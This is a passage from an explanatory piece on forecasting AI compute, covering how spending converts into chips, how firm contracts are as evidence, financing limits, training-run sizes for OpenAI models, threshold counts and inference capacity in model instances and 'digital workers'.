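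The same problem affects estimates based on Anthropic's latest spending. At $1.45 per H100e-hour, nearly $10 billion a quarter would rent 3.1 million H100e, but at Google's price it would rent only 1 million. The second figure is too low, because Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 and added around 480,000 at Colossus 1 and New Carlisle in the first half of 2026, for a total of about 1.7 million. These figures only narrow the estimate to about 1.7–3.1 million H100e.

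### Converting a year's capital expenditure

Converting capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets, into H100e takes two steps. Microsoft announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of it, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers, then divided that by an assumed cost of $23,000 per H100e to get 2.4 million H100e.

Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) puts the five largest companies' stated spending plans for 2026 at about $750 billion. Dean's 2025 figures for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta average 57% of spending on AI servers and about $22,000 per H100e. If the five companies spent the same share on servers in 2026 and the cost per H100e fell by a factor of 1.4, as Dean expected, they would buy 27 million H100e at about $15,700 each. If the cost didn't fall, they would buy 19 million.

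The lower result is more believable. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power, using only GB200 servers, costs $38 billion up front. At 809 watts per H100e, the whole site costs about $31,000 per H100e. Even if the five companies spent all $750 billion on such sites, they would get only 24 million H100e. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost as high as $50 billion a gigawatt. At that price, they would get 19 million.

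The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. A forecaster who converted the January figure into chips would have estimated a third fewer than one who used the July figure. Some of each year's money also pays for buildings that will hold the following year's chips, so a year's spending doesn't correspond exactly to the capacity added that year.

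Even a good conversion shows only what the owners will have, so a forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic still needs contracts.

### How firm each kind of evidence is

The table ranks evidence from firmest to weakest, with examples mostly from Epoch AI's research.

| Evidence | Example | Use in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running under a signed lease | Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 | Count in full |
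| Signed lease, with financing and hardware orders | Anthropic's lease of more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs | Count as deliveries are due |
| Signed contract for capacity that will open in stages | Meta's $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave | Count gradually, allowing for delays |
| Budget for the current year | OpenAI's $50 billion for compute in 2026 | Convert with a range of prices |
| Internal target for a later year | OpenAI's gigawatts for 2027 | Use as a high case |
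| Options and headline gigawatts | Broadcom's platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 | Leave out until customers sign |

Even after a contract is signed, the compute can take a long time to arrive. Meta's agreement with CoreWeave is worth about $2.3 billion a year when fully running. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that in early 2026 Meta was paying at most a third of that rate. Anyone who counted the full contract from the start would have credited Meta with at least three times the capacity it was paying for.

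An option is weaker still, and some options add no chips within three years. The cloud company Fluidstack has a ten-year lease on a New York data centre for Anthropic, with two five-year extension options. These could keep the site available into the 2040s, but they don't add chips by 2029.

Different announcements can also describe the same capacity. In November 2025 Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Later disclosures covered more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs and 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. The data centres will house the TPUs, so adding the two figures to get 2.4 gigawatts would double-count capacity.

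### Whether financing will limit growth

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses that Anthropic project to test whether AI companies can borrow enough to keep growing. When Anthropic announced the project, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

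The largest part is $34.5 billion for the TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom benefits because it sells the chips. Google has similarly promised to cover part of the losses on the data centre loans if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

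Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, so they were willing to take some risk on Anthropic itself. They charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the payment schedule also helps forecast computing capacity. They expect to have paid out about $24 billion, or 70% of the total, by summer 2027. If the hardware arrives in proportion to the payments, Anthropic would gain at least 0.7 gigawatts by then. That is about 700,000 H100e at the efficiency of Google's existing TPUs, and newer TPUs would provide more.

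The large cloud companies' finances are less reassuring. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* summarises Epoch AI's finding that capital expenditure at the five largest was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before investment) was growing 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) had already fallen from about $26 billion a year to $1.2 billion.

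Each year, spending would grow by a factor of 1.38 (1.7 / 1.23) relative to cash flow. By mid-2027, the companies would need to fund about a quarter of their spending from other sources. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion of capital expenditure in 2027, so they would need at least $250 billion from those sources, before counting dividends or debt repayments.

Investors have recently supplied that much money. Axios reported that the five companies had raised $255 billion from shares and bonds by early June 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Covering the gap in 2027 therefore looks feasible. If the trends continued until mid-2028, outside money would have to cover almost half of a much larger total, which is harder to imagine unless AI revenue grows enough to speed up cash flow.

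The Anthropic deal also doesn't show that every company can borrow on such terms. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Such companies depend heavily on outside money and may not have a supplier like Broadcom to guarantee their debt. Google's guarantees depend on its own finances, and it is one of the five companies whose spending is outrunning their cash flow. A fall in investors' confidence could therefore hurt the guarantors and the developers at the same time.

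### Longer lead times

Spending may also take longer to turn into usable compute as projects grow. Second and Ho (2025) argue in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that larger projects take longer to complete, so each further increase in scale arrives later than past growth would suggest. They also expect investors to become more cautious as the sums rise, funding one large increase and seeing what it earns before deciding on the next.

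Lead time is the delay between committing money and having usable compute. Like the lag between a chip's sale and its installation, it slows growth only if it lengthens. Companies that quadruple their orders each year increase them tenfold in 1.66 years. If projects ten times as large took an extra year to finish (an invented figure), finished capacity would take 2.66 years to grow tenfold, so it would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of fourfold.

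Developers can avoid some of this delay. Anthropic split its project between five sites so that several smaller data centres could be built in parallel. This helps with total capacity, but less with a training run that needs most of its chips in one place. Renting existing chips is faster still. Anthropic got Colossus 1 without waiting for construction because SpaceX already had it running. But renting existing chips raises a developer's share of the world total, so it becomes harder as the leading companies' combined share approaches its ceiling.

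## From a developer's capacity to the size of a training run

A developer's total capacity sets an upper limit on its next training run, but most of its chips are usually serving users, running experiments, generating training data or training other models. Estimating the size of a single run from total capacity is therefore the most uncertain part of the calculation.

### Agent-1, one factor at a time

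Dean's figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for AI 2027's Agent-1 assumes that OpenAI devotes 40% of its 1.62 million H100e, or about 650,000, to the model for eight months.

The 1.62 million figure looks sound because it is close to Epoch AI's 1.74 million for the end of 2025. The other factors are harder to check. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the rest at Dean's values.

| Factor | Dean's value | Range tried | Training compute (10^27 FLOP) |
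|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's capacity | 1.62 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 3.1–5.5 |
| Fraction given to the run | 40% | 10–40% | 1.0–4.1 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 20–40% | 2.7–5.4 |
| Length of the run | 8 months | 3–8 months | 1.5–4.1 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit | 4.1 or 8.2 |

Halving any factor halves the result, so the fraction of capacity given to the run adds the most uncertainty only because its plausible range is the widest. Learning how OpenAI divides its chips would improve the estimate more than halving the uncertainty about how many chips it has.

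### How OpenAI spent its compute in 2024

The best public evidence on this comes from financial documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. They list the year's spending as $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. On that assumption, it spent $5 billion on compute for research and development, and $6.8 billion on compute in total.

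Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced. It put these at about $500 million, or 7% of the total. Serving users took about a quarter. The remaining two-thirds went to experiments, synthetic data (training examples that a model generates), models that OpenAI never released and other research.

The figures are rough because the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. But an error of a few hundred million dollars in the total would not change the result much.

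Dean's 40% is close to the 44% share that OpenAI labelled "training compute", but Epoch AI can trace only about a sixth of that money to final runs. Dean's own example for 2024 has a main run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on 100,000 for two and a half months. With an average of 250,000 H100s available all year, these add up to 22% of OpenAI's chip time, and the main run alone to 13%. One model is therefore likely to get much less than 40%.

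Applying a yearly share to a shorter run would cause another error. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of that period, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, the run used about 63,000 chips for four months. That was a quarter of OpenAI's average capacity while the run lasted, but about 8% of the year's chip time. A forecaster can calculate the run's compute from 25% of average capacity over four months or 8% over a full year.

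If OpenAI's final runs together took 7% of a year's chip time on 1.62 million H100e, they would total about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP at 30% utilisation. That is roughly a quarter of Dean's figure for Agent-1, and the largest single run would be somewhat smaller than the total.

OpenAI's pattern in 2024 was not unusual. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' released models.

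| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy methods that already work. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose cost is very uncertain. Without those models, the share falls to about 12%. All of these shares measure spending, and experiments often leave chips idle between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

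### How many chips one run can use

A developer can't always combine its chips into one run. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The chips split each batch of text between them, then combine their calculated adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. If the chips are at two sites, those adjustments have to travel between the sites.

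Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the adjustments take 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total. A link that carries 1 terabit a second needs 16 seconds to send them. If each batch takes 30 seconds to compute and the chips wait for the transfer, they are idle 35% of the time. Developers can shorten the wait by using faster links or by sending data while the chips are still computing.

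OpenAI ran into this limit with GPT-4.5 and had to train the model across several clusters. *GPT-4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster". Dean had assumed that OpenAI used a single cluster of about 100,000 H100s, though he expected later runs to span two or three data centres.

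Agent-1 would have needed at least that much linking. Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest in the world, had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, fewer than the 650,000 in Dean's calculation.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Chips that only generate attempts occasionally need an updated copy of the model, but they don't have to exchange data after every batch. A developer that does more reinforcement learning can therefore use more of its scattered chips to train one model.

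### How long a run lasts

GPT-4.5's run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and Dean says GPT-4's took three months in 2022. Agent-1's run takes eight months, but that includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

Longer runs give more FLOP on the same chips, but a developer that is growing quickly pays a price for starting early. Suppose its capacity grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the release date is fixed, and the run uses a constant fraction of the chips available on its first day. A run of $L$ years then starts with capacity smaller by a factor of $g^{L}$ than at release, so:

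$$\text{training FLOP} \propto L \times g^{-L}, \qquad \text{which is largest when } L = \frac{1}{\ln g}$$

If capacity quadruples every year, the best run length is 0.72 years, or just under nine months. Six-month and twelve-month runs both give 94% of the maximum compute, and a three-month run gives 67%. Eight months is a reasonable choice for Agent-1. The first table's range for run length is too pessimistic under this formula. Cutting Agent-1's run to three months would reduce its compute by about a third, rather than more than half, if OpenAI used the extra five months to add chips before starting.

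The best length for a training run is longer when capacity grows more slowly. If capacity grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the best length would be 13 months. Algorithmic progress shortens it, because a developer that starts later can use newer methods.

### Utilisation falls as reinforcement learning grows

In a footnote, Dean puts utilisation at 35% for pre-training and 20% for post-training (all later training, now largely reinforcement learning). He also assumes that OpenAI split its 2025 training compute evenly between the two. Average utilisation is then 27.5%, which lowers the estimate of Agent-1's training compute from 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^27.

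Utilization could be much lower during reinforcement learning, because generating attempts requires inference, and chips doing inference spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. At 5%, the average for an even split would be 20%, and Agent-1's total would fall to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. None of these numbers was measured on a recent OpenAI run.

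A developer can therefore reduce its training FLOP without using fewer chips. If it moved from 80% pre-training to an even split between pre-training and reinforcement learning, its average utilisation would fall from 32% to 27.5% on Dean's numbers, or from 29% to 20% if reinforcement learning ran at 5% utilisation. The change might still produce a better model, so a lower FLOP total doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is short of hardware.

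### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, yet GPT-5, its flagship model that year, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers this very likely in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although OpenAI has not confirmed it. Each earlier whole-numbered version of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the previous one. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

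The main reason was a change in what developers could achieve with extra compute. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

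OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken longer. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs tasks and data that take time to build. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it did as much post-training as it could in the time available.

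GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI had more hardware. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who had multiplied GPT-4.5's training compute by the growth in OpenAI's chips would have wrongly predicted a larger final run for GPT-5.

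Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers could expand post-training with little effect on total compute only while it was a small part of the total. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and post-training uses 1. Increasing post-training tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, developers would need much more total compute within about a year. Epoch AI also warned that shortages of data or suitable tasks could hold training back.

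The prediction seems to have been right. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the model as the product of its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive gave a similar number and identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. (PC Gamer calls them server racks, but each of those racks holds 72 GPUs.)

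No public estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training FLOP seems to have existed by October 2026, but the chip count allows a rough one. At 2.53 H100e each, 100,000 chips provide 253,000 H100e. Running at 30% utilisation for three to six months, they would perform 0.6–1.2 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits. *GPT-6*, an independent tracking page, puts pre-training roughly between January and July 2026, which matches the longer period. Astra's chips could have matched GPT-4.5's training compute in 65 days, even if GPT-4.5 had used 100,000 H100s for 165 days, the top of Epoch AI's ranges.

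Astra also provides newer evidence about the fraction of a developer's compute that goes into one run. Its 253,000 H100e were about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and a smaller fraction by the middle of 2026. The true fraction may be higher, because OpenAI said "more than" 100,000 and could have used other sites for reinforcement learning, but it would have to be several times higher to reach 40%.

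Nvidia's chief executive also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models. If they are the same type, they amount to about 1 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure for the whole Abilene site. A six-month run on all of them would perform about 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, but OpenAI may not use them all for one run.

### Why training runs can grow faster than the stock

The compute in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The largest runs could grow faster than the installed base because they started out using a tiny share of the world's chips. With growth factors of 4.5 for the runs and 2.3 for the chips, that share roughly doubles each year.

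Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the cost of the hardware for the largest run grew by a factor of about 3 a year. Longer runs and chips with more performance per dollar accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

The trend also describes the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. The best model on the market can therefore use less training compute than the trend predicts, as GPT-5 did.

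Once their share of the world's chips stops rising, leading developers could still give each run a larger fraction of their own chips. Going from 10% to 40% would multiply training compute by 4. Lengthening runs from four months to eight would multiply it by about another 1.5, after allowing for the earlier start on fewer chips. Together, these changes would multiply training compute by about 6, enough to keep it growing 4.5 times a year for about three more years if the world's stock of chips grew 2.5 times a year.

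Doing this would leave less compute for other uses, however. Serving users took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2024. If that share stayed the same and final runs took 40% all year, the share left for experiments and other research would fall from two-thirds to about a third. Developers would have to find new methods with a smaller share of their chips, or serve fewer customers while needing more revenue. Growth in training compute seems more likely to slow towards the growth rate of the chip stock before developers exhaust these options.

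### Counting models above a threshold

Forecasters can also divide a compute total among models to predict how many will exceed a given amount of training compute. This number matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

Epoch AI's forecast first estimates the largest training run each year from investment, chip prices and run length. It then takes the distribution of training compute since 2010, with each model expressed as a fraction of the largest run of its time. Usually a few models are near the top and many are far below it. The forecast adjusts this distribution for the number of models expected near the top, scales it by the expected number of notable models, and counts the models above the compute threshold.

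| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The totals count versions of a model that share one large pre-training run as a single model. They cover only models well known or influential enough to enter Epoch AI's database, so the number of all models above a threshold could be higher, especially for low thresholds.

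The method can also check a forecast of large runs, because all the runs have to fit on the available hardware. Suppose a forecast has one run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year and ten others averaging 1.5 × 10^27. They total 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would keep 2.1 million H100e busy all year at 30% utilisation. If final runs take 7% of developers' compute, the developers would need about 30 million H100e in total. On the sales trend, roughly that many would have been running worldwide in September 2026, and leading developers have at most about half of them. The forecast would have to include fewer large runs or assume that developers use much less compute for everything else. Epoch AI made a similar check on electricity and lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the first version needed an unreasonable amount of power in 2030.

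Such a forecast is difficult to check afterwards because developers rarely publish training compute. Estimates for GPT-4.5, for example, fall on both sides of 10^26 FLOP. Its estimated chips and run length imply 0.9–4.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI also compared its test scores with those of models whose compute is known, and estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The same mid-2025 review found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be, so even for existing models, the true count could be up to two-thirds higher than the confirmed one.

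### Training pauses

A developer can also stop training while its chips remain installed and powered. The *GPT-6* tracking page reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing, after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" risk level.

Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month run. If the paused run had been using 253,000 H100e at 20% utilisation, it would have lost about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. Shipment records and satellite images would show no change, and OpenAI could have used the chips for other work during the pause.

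The effect of a pause on a forecast depends on whether the developer delays the release. If the release date stays fixed, a three-month pause in an eight-month run removes 38% of the compute. If the developer delays the release by three months, the model gets all its planned compute. A forecaster who expects more pauses should therefore allow for later completion dates as well as smaller runs, and leave the estimate of the developer's hardware unchanged.

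## Forecasting usage from users and model instances

Chips that a developer isn't using for training or research can serve users. A forecaster can estimate how many copies of a model those chips could run, or how many chips the expected number of users will need. Both estimates require counting tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, and a model writes its answer one token at a time.

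A model instance is one stream of work for one user or task, and many instances can share the same chips. The calculation from supply is:

$$\text{instances} = \frac{\text{chips used for inference} \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}{\text{tokens per second per instance}}$$

If a company has 1 million chips for inference, each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each instance needs 50 (invented numbers), the company can run 40 million instances at once. The calculation from demand is:

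$$\text{FLOP per day} = \text{users} \times \text{instances per user} \times \text{hours active} \times \text{tokens per hour} \times \text{FLOP per token}$$

Dividing the result by the FLOP that one chip really performs in a day gives the number of chips needed.

### A demand example: coding agents

Coding agents, which write, run and correct software over many steps, are among the heaviest uses of AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives most of the numbers for an estimate, but the numbers of agents and hours below are assumptions.

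| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 14 million | About 30 million software engineers, 47% of whom use AI daily |
| Instances per user | 2 | Assumption |
| Hours active per day | 4 | Assumption |
| Output tokens per hour | 126,000 | 35 a second, about the slowest speed users accept |
| FLOP per output token | 1.66 trillion | Kimi K2.6, reading 25 input tokens for each one it writes |

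Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 64 billion FLOP. The model processes 26 tokens for every one it writes, so each written token takes 1.66 trillion FLOP, the figure in the table.

A user running two agents for four hours a day would generate about 1 million output tokens daily. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in one month. Serving 14 million such users would take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day. At 10% of rated 8-bit speed, this would occupy 1.4 million H100e, or roughly a tenth of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025.

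The number of users is probably the smallest problem with this estimate, even though the 47% comes from a mid-2025 survey and is likely too low now. Utilisation during inference could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, which alone would change the estimate from 2.7 million H100e at the low end to 0.5 million at the high end. Demand also varies during the day. If the busiest hour had twice the average demand, the developer would need twice as many chips or would have to make some users wait.

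Caching could reduce the total much more. An agent sends the model nearly the same input at every step, with a little added, so the chips can reuse cached calculations. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of SemiAnalysis, published a set of agent sessions in which over 95% of the input was already cached. At that rate, the model would process only 2.25 tokens for each one it wrote, and the 1.4 million H100e would fall to about 120,000.

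### Why rated speed is a poor guide to serving

Serving a request has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and store the results in the cache. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer. For every new token, the chips read the model's parameters and each user's cache from memory, but they do little arithmetic with what they read. Arithmetic speed therefore tends to limit prefill, and memory bandwidth tends to limit decoding.

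Epoch AI worked through the timing for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips. With 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes 0.87 seconds. All the users in a batch share that reading time. If each has an 8,000-token input, each one adds about 0.5 milliseconds for reading their cache and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can do arithmetic and read memory at the same time, so a batch of $B$ users takes:

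$$t = \max(869 + 0.5B,\ 1.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and 667,000 with 869, because each read of the parameters serves all users at once. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users slows the service for everyone without increasing total output.

Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects time spent sending data between chips. Epoch AI estimated 400,000 tokens a second per rack, after allowing for a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together.

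The next table extends this to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The middle column shows the estimate a forecaster would get by dividing the chips' rated 4-bit speed by 64 billion FLOP per input or output token.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output per second from rated speed | Epoch AI's estimate | Instances at 35 tokens a second |
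|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 73 billion | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 25 billion | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 5 billion | 0.5 billion | 14 million |

Using rated speed gives a result about four times too high for short requests and ten times too high for long ones. The error grows with input length because there is a larger cache to read, and comparing each token with all the earlier ones takes arithmetic that the simple count leaves out. A forecast of how many copies the world could run could therefore change fortyfold depending on how much text each copy has in its context.

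Memory size also limits how many requests a rack can serve at once. The cache for an 8,000-token request takes about 280 megabytes, so a GB200 rack can hold the model and 46,000 such requests, but only about 2,900 requests of 128,000 tokens. When the memory is full, reading all of it once takes 23 milliseconds at the rated speed, so no user could get more than about 43 tokens a second without the guessing technique.

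Two chips with the same H100e rating can differ in memory bandwidth and capacity. The H100 and H200 use the same processor, but the think tank IFP explains that the H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five. Dean lists the H200 with a third more bandwidth and more than 50% more memory.

For whole systems, the gap can be much larger. Nvidia claims that its GB300 racks can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200, while GB200-class sites provide only about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per watt as H100 sites. The 20-fold figure is a vendor's best case for one model and one speed requirement, so using it as an average would be a mistake.

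Epoch AI designed its Inference Performance Index to give a fairer average by comparing chips on memory and the communication between them as well as on FLOP/s. Combining the index with chip sales, Epoch AI found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A forecaster who had scaled up the number of agents in line with H100e would have had an estimate 43% too low by the end of the year.

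The same gain may not recur every year. Part of it probably came from replacing eight-chip servers with racks of 72 linked chips, which owners can do only once. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which has pushed some customers back to smaller stacks, may also slow further gains.

### Many slow instances or a few fast ones

A chip generates the most tokens in total when it serves many users at once, according to a Tom's Hardware article on an inference benchmark, but each user then gets slower service. Dean calculated both extremes of this trade-off for AI 2027, assuming 1,000 chips of a kind he expected a leading developer to design for itself in 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. The assumed model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each.

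| | Most instances | Fastest instances |
|---|---|---|
| Chips holding each loaded model | 1 | 10 |
| Instances sharing it | 440 | 10 |
| Total instances on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read for each step | 16 terabytes | 5.3 terabytes |
| Speed of each instance | 45 tokens a second | 1,350 tokens a second |
| Total output | 19.8 million tokens a second | 1.35 million tokens a second |

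In the first arrangement, the caches of 440 instances fill 11 terabytes. The chip reads those caches and the model for every token, so it produces 720 / 16 = 45 tokens a second for each instance. In the second, ten chips read the model together and have very little cache to read, so each instance runs 30 times as fast. Total output falls by a factor of 15 because only ten instances share each reading of the parameters.

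Dean's figure of 440 instances depends on an unstated assumption that each instance's cache is ten times smaller than his other numbers imply. He gives each instance a history of 20,000 tokens, with 250 layers and 50,000 values per layer. Storing two sets of these values for each token, at 4 bits per value, would take 250 gigabytes per instance, so only 44 instances would fit in 11 terabytes. The assumption is reasonable because current models compress their caches heavily. Kimi K2.6, although a much smaller model, needs only about 0.7 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens.

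The speed of the slow instances looks optimistic for a different reason. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, 440 instances writing 45 tokens a second need 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s from each chip. Dean rates the chip at 100 H100e, which is about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 4 bits if speed doubles with each halving of the bit width. The chip would therefore have to run at its full rated speed, with no compute left for reading input. At the 65% of rated speed that Epoch AI measured, the instances would write about 29 tokens a second.

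For early 2027, Dean assumes a case between the extremes, with 300,000 instances running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 of these chips, or 6% of the developer's compute. Longer tasks would reduce the number of instances. If each instance kept 1 million tokens in context, as in Quilici and colleagues' benchmark, its cache would be 50 times as large and each chip would have room for about nine instances.

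A forecast of instances therefore needs a speed and a context length beside it. "440,000 copies" and "1,000 copies" can describe the same hardware.

### From instances to digital workers

Some forecasters want to know how much human work model instances could do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware in September 2025 could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks GPT-5 was able to do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

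Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could produce. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips, of which 44%, or 480,000, ran models for users. At realistic utilisation, these performed about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100–600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on demand gave a similar answer. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for business customers' software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

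The number of workers depends on how many of those tokens equal a day's human work, and here the two methods disagree:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers.
- On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI can complete, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that took a person an hour. That implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

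The METR comparison seems better because it measures finished work, whereas the first method assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one. But the METR comparison covers only software, and Epoch AI notes that for jobs such as translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take.

A third method divides computing power by the speed of a human brain, which the researcher Joe Carlsmith put at about 10^15 FLOP/s. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would then equal only about 100,000 people. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. Even 70 overstates the disagreement, because the brain method assumes minds running around the clock, while Epoch AI's estimate is based on eight-hour working days. Converted to working days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which is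 a twentieth of the median and just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

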